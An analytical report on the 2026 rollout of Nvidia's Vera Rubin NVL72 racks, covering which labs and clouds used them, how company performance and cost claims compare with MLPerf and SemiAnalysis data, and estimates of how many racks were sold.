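In its own laboratory, Nvidia can have the rack's designers on hand to replace a tray or change the firmware when something fails. It also doesn't have to keep several customers' data apart or promise that the machine will be available next week. A cloud customer needs both of those assurances and has to work through a remote connection.

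The phrase "OpenAI workloads" also leaves unclear who ran them. OpenAI's engineers may have used the rack remotely, or Nvidia's may have run programs that OpenAI supplied. Nvidia could also have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. In each case, a demanding program from a major customer can help Nvidia find faults before the racks ship in volume.

#### Did OpenAI move on to a cloud?

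The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI planned to adopt Vera Rubin at scale in the third quarter. The article also covered a Monday press briefing, most likely on July 20, at which Nvidia's Ian Buck said systems were shipping to OpenAI, Meta and several cloud companies. Buck's list of customers also included Dell, which builds the racks, so being on the list doesn't show that a company was using one for AI work.

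The "third quarter" could mean July to September or Nvidia's fiscal quarter, which ended in late October. In June, Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) expected Vera Rubin to ship to OpenAI in the fall, which fits Nvidia's fiscal quarter better. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept to this schedule.

The best later clue is from October 1, when *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) quoted OpenAI's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, as saying that the company's models had become "exceptionally good at programming Blackwell and Rubin GPUs". So OpenAI was preparing software for Rubin, and probably had some of the chips to test it on. But Tillet credited Nvidia's tools and documentation, which OpenAI could use without many racks. The product Harris announced, a faster version of GPT-6 Astra, ran on Blackwell.

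Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are the most likely hosts for OpenAI's racks, but it is not established that OpenAI was using Vera Rubin at any of them. Microsoft and Nvidia were open about OpenAI's use of the previous generation. In *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, Buck named OpenAI as the customer and gave the cluster's size as over 4,600 GPUs, or about 64 racks. Both companies would have had good reason to announce a similar Vera Rubin cluster. Their apparent silence is only weak evidence that OpenAI had none by December, because OpenAI may have asked its suppliers not to discuss it.

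### Did Anthropic, Meta or xAI have racks?

Some reports confuse the Vera Rubin rack with its CPU, which makes it look as if more labs had racks than the evidence supports. For example, the headline of a Chinese news report from July 22, *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026), combines progress on Vera Rubin with the delivery of chips to OpenAI and others. According to the article, these chips were Vera CPUs, which Nvidia had delivered to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX in June.

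The Next Web reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had named at the Computex trade fair Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle as early recipients of the platform. Its list of the first companies to receive the CPU includes the same four, along with the AI search company Perplexity, so Huang was probably talking about the CPU as well.

A lab can use Vera CPUs without Rubin GPUs. The CPUs can run the sandboxes, tests and other tools that AI agents need, while older GPUs run the model. Anthropic could have been doing this, so the June delivery doesn't show whether it had access to an NVL72.

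The evidence for xAI, now part of SpaceX, is similar. Besides the CPUs, Nvidia named "SpaceXAI" among the first companies to take its Spectrum-6 switches, but did not say what xAI would connect with the switches.

Meta is a stronger candidate because Buck's list concerned the platform as a whole. Meta operates its own data centres, so it may have received racks directly from a manufacturer, with no cloud contract to announce. But the report does not show whether Meta had complete racks in July or had started using them.

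The cloud provider, size and start date of any Vera Rubin contract have not been established for Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Thinking Machines, another American AI lab. Huang told shareholders in June that every major model developer was preparing to build on the platform, according to 郑's report. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that any of these labs had started using the racks, because preparation can take a year.

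### Agreements and plans

Among labs that had not yet used the racks, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had the largest plan. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, started SSI in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On July 27, Nvidia announced that it was investing in the startup and would give it access to Vera Rubin, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Bloomberg, cited in the article, valued the deal at multiple billions of dollars.

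SSI expects its computing power to grow by an "order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold. Outsiders would need to know how much SSI had before to estimate the number of racks. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that access to a big Nvidia computer "will let us do so". The future tense suggests the work had not begun. It is unclear which company will house the machines or when they will be ready.

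It is also hard to judge how well the rack suits SSI's work, since the company had released no notable models or papers. Nvidia could judge better because it had seen some of SSI's secret research before investing. But Nvidia was also gaining a customer, so its investment is not an independent judgement of the research. Like Nscale, SSI may spend some of Nvidia's money on Nvidia hardware.

Jane Street, the trading firm that CoreWeave quoted in June, already used CoreWeave's Blackwell and earlier Hopper GPUs. Craig Falls, its head of quantitative research, said CoreWeave's record gave the firm "the confidence to partner with them on Vera Rubin". He expected faster training runs, which would let researchers try and discard ideas more quickly. He did not mention a contract size or start date. Jane Street can't have had a Vera Rubin cluster before September, because CoreWeave later called Cognition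 its first customer for one.

Datadog appeared in the December 1 announcement of Amazon's P7 service. Buck wrote in the present tense that Datadog "taps into Vera Rubin", but Datadog's Julien Launay said that the platform "will help us train and serve" its models. Launay is the more reliable source on Datadog's work, and he described future use.

Datadog plans to use the hardware for two models. Toto looks for anomalies in time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. Scout investigates failures in customers' systems, and Launay presented it as a cheaper alternative to a frontier model. Unlike OpenAI or SSI, Datadog needs the rack mainly to train and run its models at a lower cost, and it may need only the eight-GPU version.

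Prime Intellect, a startup that trains open models, is another prospective user. In July, Nvidia wrote that Prime Intellect was continuously post-training open models on Blackwell and planned to scale up its reinforcement learning with Vera Rubin. Post-training follows a model's main training and includes most reinforcement learning of language models. Nvidia did not present the plan as a signed order.

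The table separates use from plans. For plans, the date is that of the announcement.

| Customer | Cloud or site | Date in 2026 | Kind of work | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google | By July 21 | Testing infrastructure for reinforcement learning | Used a rack | Nvidia, quoting the startup's cofounder |
| OpenAI | Nvidia's laboratory | By July 21 | Not established | Workloads ran outside a cloud | Roach |
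| Cognition | CoreWeave | From early September | Inference with SWE-2; reinforcement learning | Used a cluster | Patrizio, from the companies' announcement |
| Jane Street | CoreWeave | June 1 | Training for quantitative research | Planned | Falls, quoted by CoreWeave |
| Prime Intellect | Not established | July 17 | Reinforcement learning | Planned | Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Not established | About July 20 | Use "at scale" | Planned for the third quarter; unconfirmed | The Next Web, citing Bloomberg |
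| Mistral | Agreement with Microsoft | July 21 | Training and inference for its customers | Planned | Nvidia |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not established | July 27 | Scaling up its research | Agreed with Nvidia | SiliconANGLE |
| Datadog | Amazon | December 1 | Training and serving Toto and Scout | Planned | Launay, quoted by Buck |

The named customers are only those that agreed to publicity. Microsoft's preview must have had users, and the hyperscalers could have tried their own models on their racks. Ineffable was the first named outside customer in a cloud, but an unnamed one may have started earlier.

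### Had anyone trained or served a released model on Vera Rubin?

OpenAI did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, the best-known model of the autumn, on older hardware. It unveiled the model on September 3, and Huang wrote a few days later that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). That is about 1,400 racks.

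A large role for Vera Rubin is implausible on timing alone, because Nvidia's production shipments began in August at the earliest and a lab needs a large cluster for months to train a frontier model. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin can train the largest models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. Even at that ratio, a run on Astra's scale would need about 25,000 Rubin GPUs, or nearly 350 racks, and no cloud had announced a working cluster of that size.

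Huang added that another 400,000 GPUs were about to come online. They might include Rubin GPUs, but the Korean report *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다* (박, 2026) pointed out that he did not say what they were for or when they would start. If all of them were Rubin GPUs, they would fill about 5,600 racks and need a gigawatt of power.

Later models are harder to link to the racks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on November 17, has sections on coding, computer use, cybersecurity, safety and prices, but none on hardware. If OpenAI received its racks in the fall as planned, it could have used them for the last stages of training or for serving the models, but neither use has been confirmed.

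#### Models that ran in tests

Several models ran on the racks in tests. CoreWeave used DeepSeek-R1, a released Chinese model, for its July benchmark. Nvidia tested Ergo, the open-weight model that Amazon introduced on December 1. Both companies were measuring the racks' speed, and there is no sign that the models' answers went to real users.

Nvidia entered the Vera Rubin NVL72 in the MLPerf Training benchmarks, whose results came out on November 16. These benchmarks measure how fast a system can train a model to a set level of accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). The racks have therefore trained models successfully, but the purpose was to time the training, not to produce a model for release.

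#### Why serving probably came before training

By October, anyone with a rack could serve a released model fairly easily. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source program for running language models, announced on October 9 that the program worked on the Vera Rubin NVL72 and supported models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Rubin is similar enough to Blackwell that vLLM could reuse its Blackwell kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU, and then tune some of them for the new chip.

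A company can therefore move an existing model to Vera Rubin without retraining it, and can start with a small share of its traffic. When Amazon opened its P7 service, any customer with a reserved UltraServer could in principle have begun serving Ergo or another open model the same day. Somebody was probably serving a released model on Vera Rubin by early December, but the available evidence does not show who.

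Cognition is the strongest candidate, both for serving and for training. It had a cluster for three months, ran SWE-2 on it and used it for reinforcement learning. Because Cognition trains continuously, a version of its model released in the autumn could contain improvements from Vera Rubin even if most of the training ran on older racks. It would then be partly true that the model was trained on Vera Rubin, but only Cognition could say how much of the training ran on the new racks.

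#### Why labs say so little

Labs have several reasons to keep quiet about their hardware. Competitors can use the size and type of a cluster to estimate what a model cost and when its successor might appear. Most large labs also negotiate with more than one supplier, and publicly crediting one of them for a lab's best model may weaken the lab's position with that supplier. Customers mostly care about a model's quality, speed and price, so labs gain little commercially by naming the racks they used.

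Hardware companies, by contrast, have an incentive to publicize which models use their chips. Huang disclosed Astra's training hardware, and Harris's post about the chips that serve its fast version appeared on Nvidia's blog. If a lab had finished a major model on Vera Rubin, Nvidia would probably have asked for permission to announce it. The lack of an announcement makes it less likely that a flagship model trained mainly on Vera Rubin was already public by December. It is much weaker evidence about serving, because a lab can move traffic between GPU generations from one day to the next without announcing it.

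## How much more work did the new racks do in early tests?

At ordinary response speeds, a Vera Rubin NVL72 did roughly two to three times as much work as a GB300 rack in the tests available by early December 2026. The new rack draws more power, so the gain per megawatt was smaller, between about 1.3 and 2 times. The much larger figures in company announcements, from 10 to 30 times, mostly come from tests in which each user receives text unusually fast. CoreWeave's widely quoted tenfold gain also depends on a comparison with old software.

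Nvidia and its customers ran all of these tests, with two partial checks. MLPerf sets common rules for all entrants, and the research firm SemiAnalysis compared CoreWeave's results with its own data on older racks, though it had no Vera Rubin rack to test.

### CoreWeave's tenfold gain

In July, CoreWeave published the first speed measurements from a real Vera Rubin rack. It ran the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 and compared the new rack with a GB200 NVL72, not the more recent GB300. With each user receiving about 150 tokens a second, CoreWeave reported that the new rack produced 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt. The company's product page lists 80,000 for the GB200, which implies about 800,000 for Vera Rubin. At that speed, each megawatt could serve about 5,300 users at once on Vera Rubin and about 530 on GB200.

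The settings come from the SemiAnalysis study *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no follow-up questions. CoreWeave counted only the output tokens but included the power of every GPU, even those that only processed the input.

Both racks used the four-bit NVFP4 format and spread the model's experts over many GPUs. They also used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens at once and then checks them, and disaggregated serving, in which some GPUs process the input while others generate the answer.

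Ibarra and colleagues noted that the new rack was an engineering sample from Dell with no scale-out network. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) was therefore wrong to call the test "early production runs". A single rack is still enough to test NVLink.

The baseline is a bigger problem, because CoreWeave's GB200 results dated from 2025. SiliconANGLE reported that better software had raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. If all of that improvement came after CoreWeave's baseline and applied at 150 tokens a second, the tenfold lead would shrink to about 2.5 times.

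Ibarra and colleagues thought CoreWeave's use of the older baseline was fair in one respect, because Vera Rubin's software was also at an early stage and should improve. But a customer choosing between racks in 2026 needs to know how the older one performs with current software.

### Cognition's tests with its own model

Cognition, CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin customer, measured up to 4.8 times the total token throughput of a GB200 NVL72 when running its coding model SWE-2, according to Patrizio. The total counts both tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. In reinforcement learning, Cognition reported 3.8 times the output-token throughput, which the Russian technology site iXBT described as a gain per GPU. Neither report gives a baseline for the 3.8 figure, but it was most likely also the GB200.

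SWE-2 is much larger than DeepSeek-R1. Cognition built it by further training Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Ibarra and colleagues estimate that K3's parameters take up about 1.5 TB in a four-bit format. One copy needs at least six Rubin GPUs or eight GB200 GPUs, which MLPerf lists with 186 GB of memory each.

Cognition's gain was smaller than CoreWeave's, even though a large model and the long records of a coding agent should favour Vera Rubin, which has more memory than the GB200 and reads it faster. The age of the baseline probably explains much of the difference. Cognition released SWE-2 in September 2026, so its GB200 results cannot have been a year old.

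It is unclear how fast each user received text in Cognition's tests or how many racks the tests used. CoreWeave's Chen Goldberg said the gains would not reduce generation speed, which suggests that Cognition compared the two systems at similar speeds.

### From racks to megawatts

CoreWeave measured its gain per megawatt, while Cognition measured throughput without reference to power. To compare them, divide the gain per rack by the ratio of the two racks' power draws:

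gain per megawatt = gain per rack ÷ (power of the new rack ÷ power of the old rack)

Both racks have 72 GPUs, so the gain per GPU is the same as the gain per rack. The missing number is the power ratio, but Ibarra and colleagues published enough figures to work it out:

1. They estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for one in a GB200 rack. The ratio is 1.94.
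2. In CoreWeave's test at 150 tokens a second, they found that Vera Rubin produced about 8 times as many tokens per dollar. At 1.94 times the cost, it must have produced about 15.5 times as many per GPU.
3. It produced only about 10 times as many per megawatt, so each new GPU must draw about 1.55 times as much power. The figures at 200 tokens a second give 1.62.

A ratio of 1.6 is therefore a reasonable estimate. The same method gives a ratio of about 1.4 between Vera Rubin and the GB300, which draws more power than the GB200.

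Two more of their figures give the new rack's power draw. At 350 tokens a second for each user, they list 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt and a cost of $4.18 per million tokens. A GPU that costs $3.57 an hour must then produce about 237 tokens a second and draw 3.36 kilowatts. That makes 242 kilowatts for the 72-GPU rack, including its share of the building's cooling and other equipment, and implies about 150 kilowatts for a GB200 rack.

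In Cognition's inference test, Vera Rubin's 4.8-fold gain over GB200 per rack works out to about threefold per megawatt (4.8 ÷ 1.6 = 3). For reinforcement learning, the 3.8-fold gain per rack becomes about 2.4-fold per megawatt. CoreWeave's tenfold gain per megawatt is about sixteenfold per rack, so the gap between the two companies' results is wider when both are measured per rack than when 10 is compared directly with 4.8.

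The rack's 242 kilowatts are close to the 250 that CoreWeave's Peter Salanki gave as its peak, but well above the 180 implied by Nvidia's planning figure. Nvidia may be assuming tighter power control. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises software that lets a site fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, which at the full 40% would reduce 242 kilowatts per rack to 173. At 180 kilowatts for the new rack and 150 for the old one, Cognition's gain per megawatt would be a factor of 4. That comparison would be fair only if the older racks couldn't save power in the same way.

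### How the speed for each user changes the result

For each new token, a GPU reads the model's parameters from memory and uses them for a whole batch of users, which is much more efficient than reading them again for each user. But a larger batch takes longer to process, so each user waits longer for the next token. An operator who promises faster answers has to use smaller batches, which reduces the rack's total output.

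Vera Rubin's output also falls as the speed for each user rises. It produced about 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt when each user received 150 tokens a second, but only 96,446 when each received 300, a drop of almost 90%.

The older racks reach their limits sooner. As they approach the fastest speed they can manage, their output drops towards zero and the ratio between the generations shoots up. Ibarra and colleagues compared the racks at several speeds:

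| Tokens per second for each user | Gain per megawatt over GB300, July 2026 | Over GB200, July 2026 | Over GB200, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nearly 2 | About 1.8* | Under 3 at low speeds |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 | Between 1.8 and 3.6* | About 10 |
| 200 | About 4 | About 3.6* | About 6 |
| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB200 cannot reach this speed |
| 350 | GB300 cannot reach this speed | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

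*Calculated from their cost figures and a power ratio of 1.6.

The new rack has its largest lead over the 2025 baseline at CoreWeave's 150 tokens a second. That is a realistic speed for a premium service, about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of frontier models in July, according to Ibarra and colleagues. An ordinary chatbot service would be closer to the top row of the table.

The introduction to the SemiAnalysis study gives the 5.4 figure as the lead over the GB200, but the detailed comparison gives it as the lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis attributes it mainly to the GB300 running at the very end of its range, where it barely works, so the figure is a poor guide to how the new rack compares with the GB300 in normal use.

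### MLPerf's inference results

*MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) covered the first round of MLPerf's inference benchmarks to include Vera Rubin. Entrants must meet a minimum accuracy, so they cannot gain speed by letting the answers get much worse. Vera Rubin's entries were "preview" submissions from Nvidia.

Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results for DeepSeek-R1 under three sets of rules. "Offline" has no limit on waiting time. "Server" allows at most 80 milliseconds per output token, so each user gets at least 12.5 tokens a second. "Interactive" allows at most 15 milliseconds, or at least 67 tokens a second.

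| DeepSeek-R1, tokens per second for 72 GPUs | Vera Rubin | GB300 | GB200 | Gain over GB300 | Gain over GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1,183,000 | 676,000 | 523,000 | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| Server | 1,176,000 | 507,000 | 400,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Interactive | 653,000 | 260,000 | 240,000 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

In the first two rows, the older systems had 288 GPUs, so the table shows a quarter of their output. A single older rack running alone might do slightly better, which would reduce Vera Rubin's lead. In the last row, every system had 72 GPUs.

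Vera Rubin lost less than 1% of its output when the server limit applied, while the GB300 lost a quarter. The effect of time limits was clearer with a second model, Qwen3-VL, which processes images as well as text. Vera Rubin produced 1.8 times as much output as the GB300 offline and 1.9 times as much under the server limit, but 3.7 times as much when answers were due within 1.5 seconds.

These results also support the SemiAnalysis comparison. Dividing the interactive gain of 2.5 by the power ratio of 1.4 gives a gain of about 1.8 times per megawatt, and Ibarra and colleagues found nearly 2 times at similar speeds. Both are far below a tenfold gain over the GB300. The agreement makes both results more credible because the SemiAnalysis figures for the new rack came from CoreWeave, while MLPerf's came from Nvidia.

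### Nvidia's tests with AI agents

Nvidia's largest claim is that the new racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 160 tokens a second for each user.

The workload was AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. It keeps the original pauses while the agent used tools, and the growing history the model had to process at each step. Nvidia ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results when Nvidia published them.

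AgentX can measure speed in two ways. The standard measure starts when the first token appears, while the "end-to-end" measure also counts the wait before it. If an agent waits five seconds and then receives 1,000 tokens in another five, its speed is 200 tokens a second by the standard measure and 100 by the end-to-end measure.

The hardware ratings alone can't explain a thirtyfold gain. Buck says Amazon's Vera Rubin UltraServers have 2.3 times the GPU compute of its GB300 UltraServers, and Amazon says they have 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Both figures are specifications rather than test results, but they show what to expect from the chips themselves. The two racks have the same amount of GPU memory, 288 GB per chip.

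The GB300 was probably near its top speed at 160 tokens a second, as it was at 300 in the simpler DeepSeek-R1 comparison. Long sessions would lower the top speed, because a GPU has to read the user's stored history as well as the model's parameters for every new token. If so, the result would be useful to a company that needs fast coding agents but wouldn't apply to slower work.

Two other Nvidia results fit this pattern. Buck reported a tenfold "performance increase" over the GB300 for Amazon's Ergo model "with high interactivity" (a high speed for each user), but did not give the speed or say whether the gain was per GPU or per megawatt. Koparkar reported a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt on MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark whose workload Nvidia (2026) described as agents that carry a growing history from one turn to the next.

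In a separate test, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran the NVL72 together with additional hardware, Groq 3 LPX. According to Nvidia, the combined system produced 3,400 output tokens a second with Google's small Gemma 4 31B model, four times as fast as the nearest alternative (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*). The result doesn't show what the NVL72 can do alone.

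The next table shows the main inference results on a common basis. An asterisk marks values calculated with power ratios of 1.6 for the GB200 and 1.4 for the GB300.

| Tester | Model and conditions | Baseline | Gain per rack | Gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | DeepSeek-R1, 150 tokens a second for each user | GB200, 2025 | 16* | 10 |
| Cognition | SWE-2, speed not established | GB200 | Up to 4.8 | Up to 3* |
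| Nvidia, in MLPerf | DeepSeek-R1, offline | GB300 | 1.75 | 1.3* |
| Nvidia, in MLPerf | DeepSeek-R1, at least 67 tokens a second | GB300 | 2.5 | 1.8* |
| Nvidia, in MLPerf | Qwen3-VL, answers within 1.5 seconds | GB300 | 3.7 | 2.7* |
| Nvidia, with AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 160 tokens a second | GB300 | Up to 42* | Up to 30 |

The speedup also depends on which older rack is used for comparison. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the throughput on the GB300 as on the GB200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that ratio, a new rack with ten times the throughput of the GB200 would have about 3.5 times that of the GB300.

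All these figures are likely to change as programmers tune their software for the new chips. For example, Ibarra and colleagues saw no sign that CoreWeave had used the feature behind Rubin's "sparse" rating, and Nvidia had not published data on how it affects the accuracy of a model's answers.

### Does training need a quarter of the GPUs, or a quarter fewer?

In June, CoreWeave made two different claims about how many GPUs training would need. It promised "up to one-fourth fewer GPUs" than Blackwell in its press release, but "one-fourth the GPUs" in its engineering post. A job that needs 1,000 Blackwell GPUs would need at least 750 Rubin GPUs under the first claim but only 250 under the second.

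Nvidia's own announcement, which the press release cites, makes the second claim, so "one-fourth fewer" was probably a slip. Nvidia projected its figure for training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month. No company has published a test on that scale.

The best measurements come from the MLPerf Training results of November 16. Nvidia (2026) reported up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the generation of chips in the GB300. If each GPU works twice as fast, the same job needs half as many GPUs, or 500 in the example.

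One test used DeepSeek-V3, a model the same size as DeepSeek-R1. Vera Rubin finished it in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, enough to fill more than 14 racks, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026). The benchmark covers only a short stretch of training, and its times mean little without the number of GPUs. CoreWeave had earlier completed a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in two minutes on older racks, presumably many more of them.

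EconoTimes also reported a scaling efficiency of about 97%, so adding GPUs sped up the work almost in proportion. Vera Rubin came first in six of the seven tests. Koparkar wrote that Nvidia had won all of them, so one of its older systems presumably won the seventh. Schilling (2026), however, reported in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google had kept pace.

Nvidia made its projection against "Blackwell", which could mean the slower GB200. CoreWeave rates a GB200 rack at about 720 petaflops in NVFP4 on its product page, and Vera Rubin's training rating of 2,520 petaflops is 3.5 times as high. Even if the chips ran at their full rated speed, a 3.5-fold increase would not quite cut the number of GPUs to a quarter, so the rest of the gain would have to come from faster memory and links.

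In MLPerf, Vera Rubin at most doubled the GB300's performance, while Amazon's compute figure would predict a gain of 2.3 times. If it fell short of its rated gain over the GB200 by the same proportion, the actual gain would be about three times, and the job would need a third of the GPUs. Needing only "a quarter" of the GPUs is therefore possible for a huge model that depends heavily on the new links, but the published tests support a third to a half.

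### Can customers check "one-tenth the cost per million tokens"?

Tests by Nvidia's customers don't quite support its July claim that Vera Rubin produced tokens at one-tenth of the GB200's cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that in CoreWeave's DeepSeek-R1 test, the new rack's cost per token was at best about one-eighth of the 2025 baseline. Compared with a GB200 running July 2026 software, its cost was about two thirds as much at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second and a third as much at 200 to 250.

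Those estimates cover the cost of owning and running a rack, not what a cloud charges for it. A customer's cost per token is the rent divided by the number of tokens produced, so even without a published rental price, customers can work out what rent would make the claim hold.

With its gain of 4.8, Cognition would pay a tenth as much per token only if CoreWeave rented out the new rack for 0.48 times the price of the GB200 rack, which is implausible while the new racks are scarce. If the rent rose in line with the cost of ownership, by a factor of 1.94, Cognition would pay about 40% as much per token as before. If CoreWeave charged the same price per megawatt for both racks, Cognition would pay about a third as much.

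In its post on the AgentX test, Nvidia claimed a cost per token up to 35 times lower than the GB300's. This is hard to reconcile with its claimed gain of up to 30 times per megawatt. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, a Rubin GPU costs 1.5 times as much to own as one in a GB300 rack and draws 1.4 times the power, so a 30-fold gain per megawatt should make the cost per token only about 28 times lower. Nvidia may have taken its two maximums from different speeds or assumed a lower price for the rack.

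The new rack may save very little money on jobs that don't need quick responses, such as those left running overnight. In MLPerf's offline test, Vera Rubin produced 1.75 times as many tokens as the GB300, so if it cost 1.5 times as much, each token would be only about 14% cheaper. If a cloud charged more than 1.75 times as much, the GB300 would be cheaper for these jobs.

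## How fast did the rollout go, and what limited it?

CoreWeave went from its first announced rack to its first customer cluster in about three months, and it is the only cloud with reasonably firm dates for both. Much of that time passed before Nvidia began production shipments in August 2026. Nvidia sold almost $20 billion of Vera Rubin hardware in the quarter that ended on October 25, probably 2,000 to 2,800 racks. A shortage of parts limited the total, while finished buildings, power and money strongly influenced who received racks first.

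### From first rack to first customer

Amazon has a confirmed date for general availability but not for its first rack, while the other clouds have confirmed dates only for their first racks.

| Cloud | First announced rack, 2026 | First outside use | Time between them | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | May 31 | Early September | About 3 months | Not established; "limited availability" after 4 months |
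| Microsoft | March 13, in a laboratory | By November 19, in a preview | At most about 8 months | Still in preview on November 19 |
| Google | By July 21 | By July 21 | Not established | Planned for November; unconfirmed |
| Oracle | By June 17 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Nebius | By about July 24 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | Not established | By December 1 | Not established | December 1 |

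Google's rack became public only when a startup was already working on it, so the real interval could be days or months. Microsoft's eight months is an upper limit, because some customers probably had access before the November conference.

CoreWeave took about three months to go from its first validated rack to a running customer cluster. It validated the rack on June 1, about two months before production shipments began. By August 25, according to Mitchell, it was using its Ethernet network in production to connect Vera Rubin racks, so it had more than one. Cognition's cluster started about two weeks later. CoreWeave therefore probably spent much of the summer waiting for hardware, and needed only about a month from the start of production shipments to give a customer a cluster.

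### Was it faster than Blackwell?

According to Nvidia, the largest clouds needed only about a month to put Vera Rubin into production, twice as fast as they had managed with Grace Blackwell (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026).

That month probably runs from the arrival of production racks to the first real work on them, which could be the cloud's own. It can't start with the first rack, since Microsoft had one in March. "Grace Blackwell" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the GB200 or the GB300. The GB200 was Nvidia's first rack of this kind, so halving its time would be a smaller achievement than halving the GB300's. Outsiders cannot check the claim without the dates behind it.

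A faster start is plausible, though. On Nvidia's August earnings call, Jensen Huang said the first generation had forced the company to reinvent its supply chain, systems and software. Vera Rubin is the third generation of 72-GPU racks, and clouds already had liquid cooling, management tools and trained staff from the first two.

Amazon opened its GB300 service on December 2, 2025, and its Vera Rubin service on December 1, 2026. It therefore kept up with Nvidia's yearly product cycle, but these dates don't show how quickly it installed either generation of rack.

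Nvidia's partners met the January promise of products in the second half of 2026, but ordinary customers had to wait for most of that half. Ineffable Intelligence was using Google's hardware within the first three weeks of July, CoreWeave began limited service at about the start of October, and Amazon opened its service at the start of December. By early December, all eight clouds Nvidia had named, except possibly Lambda, had switched on at least one rack.

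### How much hardware did Nvidia sell?

Nvidia published revenue for Vera Rubin, but *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that the company gave no shipment count or average price. Nvidia's November 17 announcement says only that the NVL72 "has shipped". The revenue figure comes from that evening's earnings call, as reported in Chinese by the financial site Eastmoney in *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

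| Kind of figure | What Nvidia reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Purchase orders from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and system builder by August 26 | Sizes and delivery dates |
| Shipments | Production shipments from August | Number of racks |
| Revenue | Nearly $20 billion from Vera Rubin in the quarter to October 25 | How much of the hardware was running in a data centre |
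| Forecast | $130 billion of total revenue in the following quarter | Vera Rubin's share |

Vera Rubin sales were close to plan. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected Vera Rubin to provide about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter. The actual share was between 18% and 19% of $107.6 billion. Total sales beat the forecast, so Vera Rubin's revenue in dollars was still roughly what Kress's percentage had implied.

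The revenue also helps to settle when production shipments began. Nvidia could hardly have earned $20 billion in the last few days of the quarter, so TecStudio's late-October date must either be wrong or refer to something narrower than Kress's August date. Nvidia may have recorded revenue when it sold chips and boards to the companies that assemble the racks, and some complete racks may have followed weeks later.

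#### A rough count of racks

On the August call, Kress valued Nvidia's sales opportunity at about $40 billion for each gigawatt of data centre that uses Vera Rubin. At that rate, $20 billion of hardware would fill half a gigawatt. The number of racks then depends on how much power each one needs:

- At Nvidia's planning figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, half a gigawatt supports 200,000 GPUs, or about 2,800 racks.
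- At the 242 kilowatts per rack implied by SemiAnalysis's estimates, it supports about 2,070 racks, or 149,000 GPUs.
- Nvidia also expects a planned 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI to hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is 2.8 kilowatts each, which gives about 2,450 racks.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Kress's $40 billion includes networking and Groq hardware, so a customer who bought only the racks would get more of them for the same money. But some of the revenue may come from boards with eight Rubin GPUs or from CPUs sold separately. The estimate also counts hardware sold, which can spend weeks in assembly, transport and testing before anyone uses it.

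The largest documented Vera Rubin run, in the MLPerf training tests, used 1,024 GPUs, less than 1% of even the low estimate of 149,000. Most of the hardware must have gone to customers who did not announce how they were using it, or was not yet in service.

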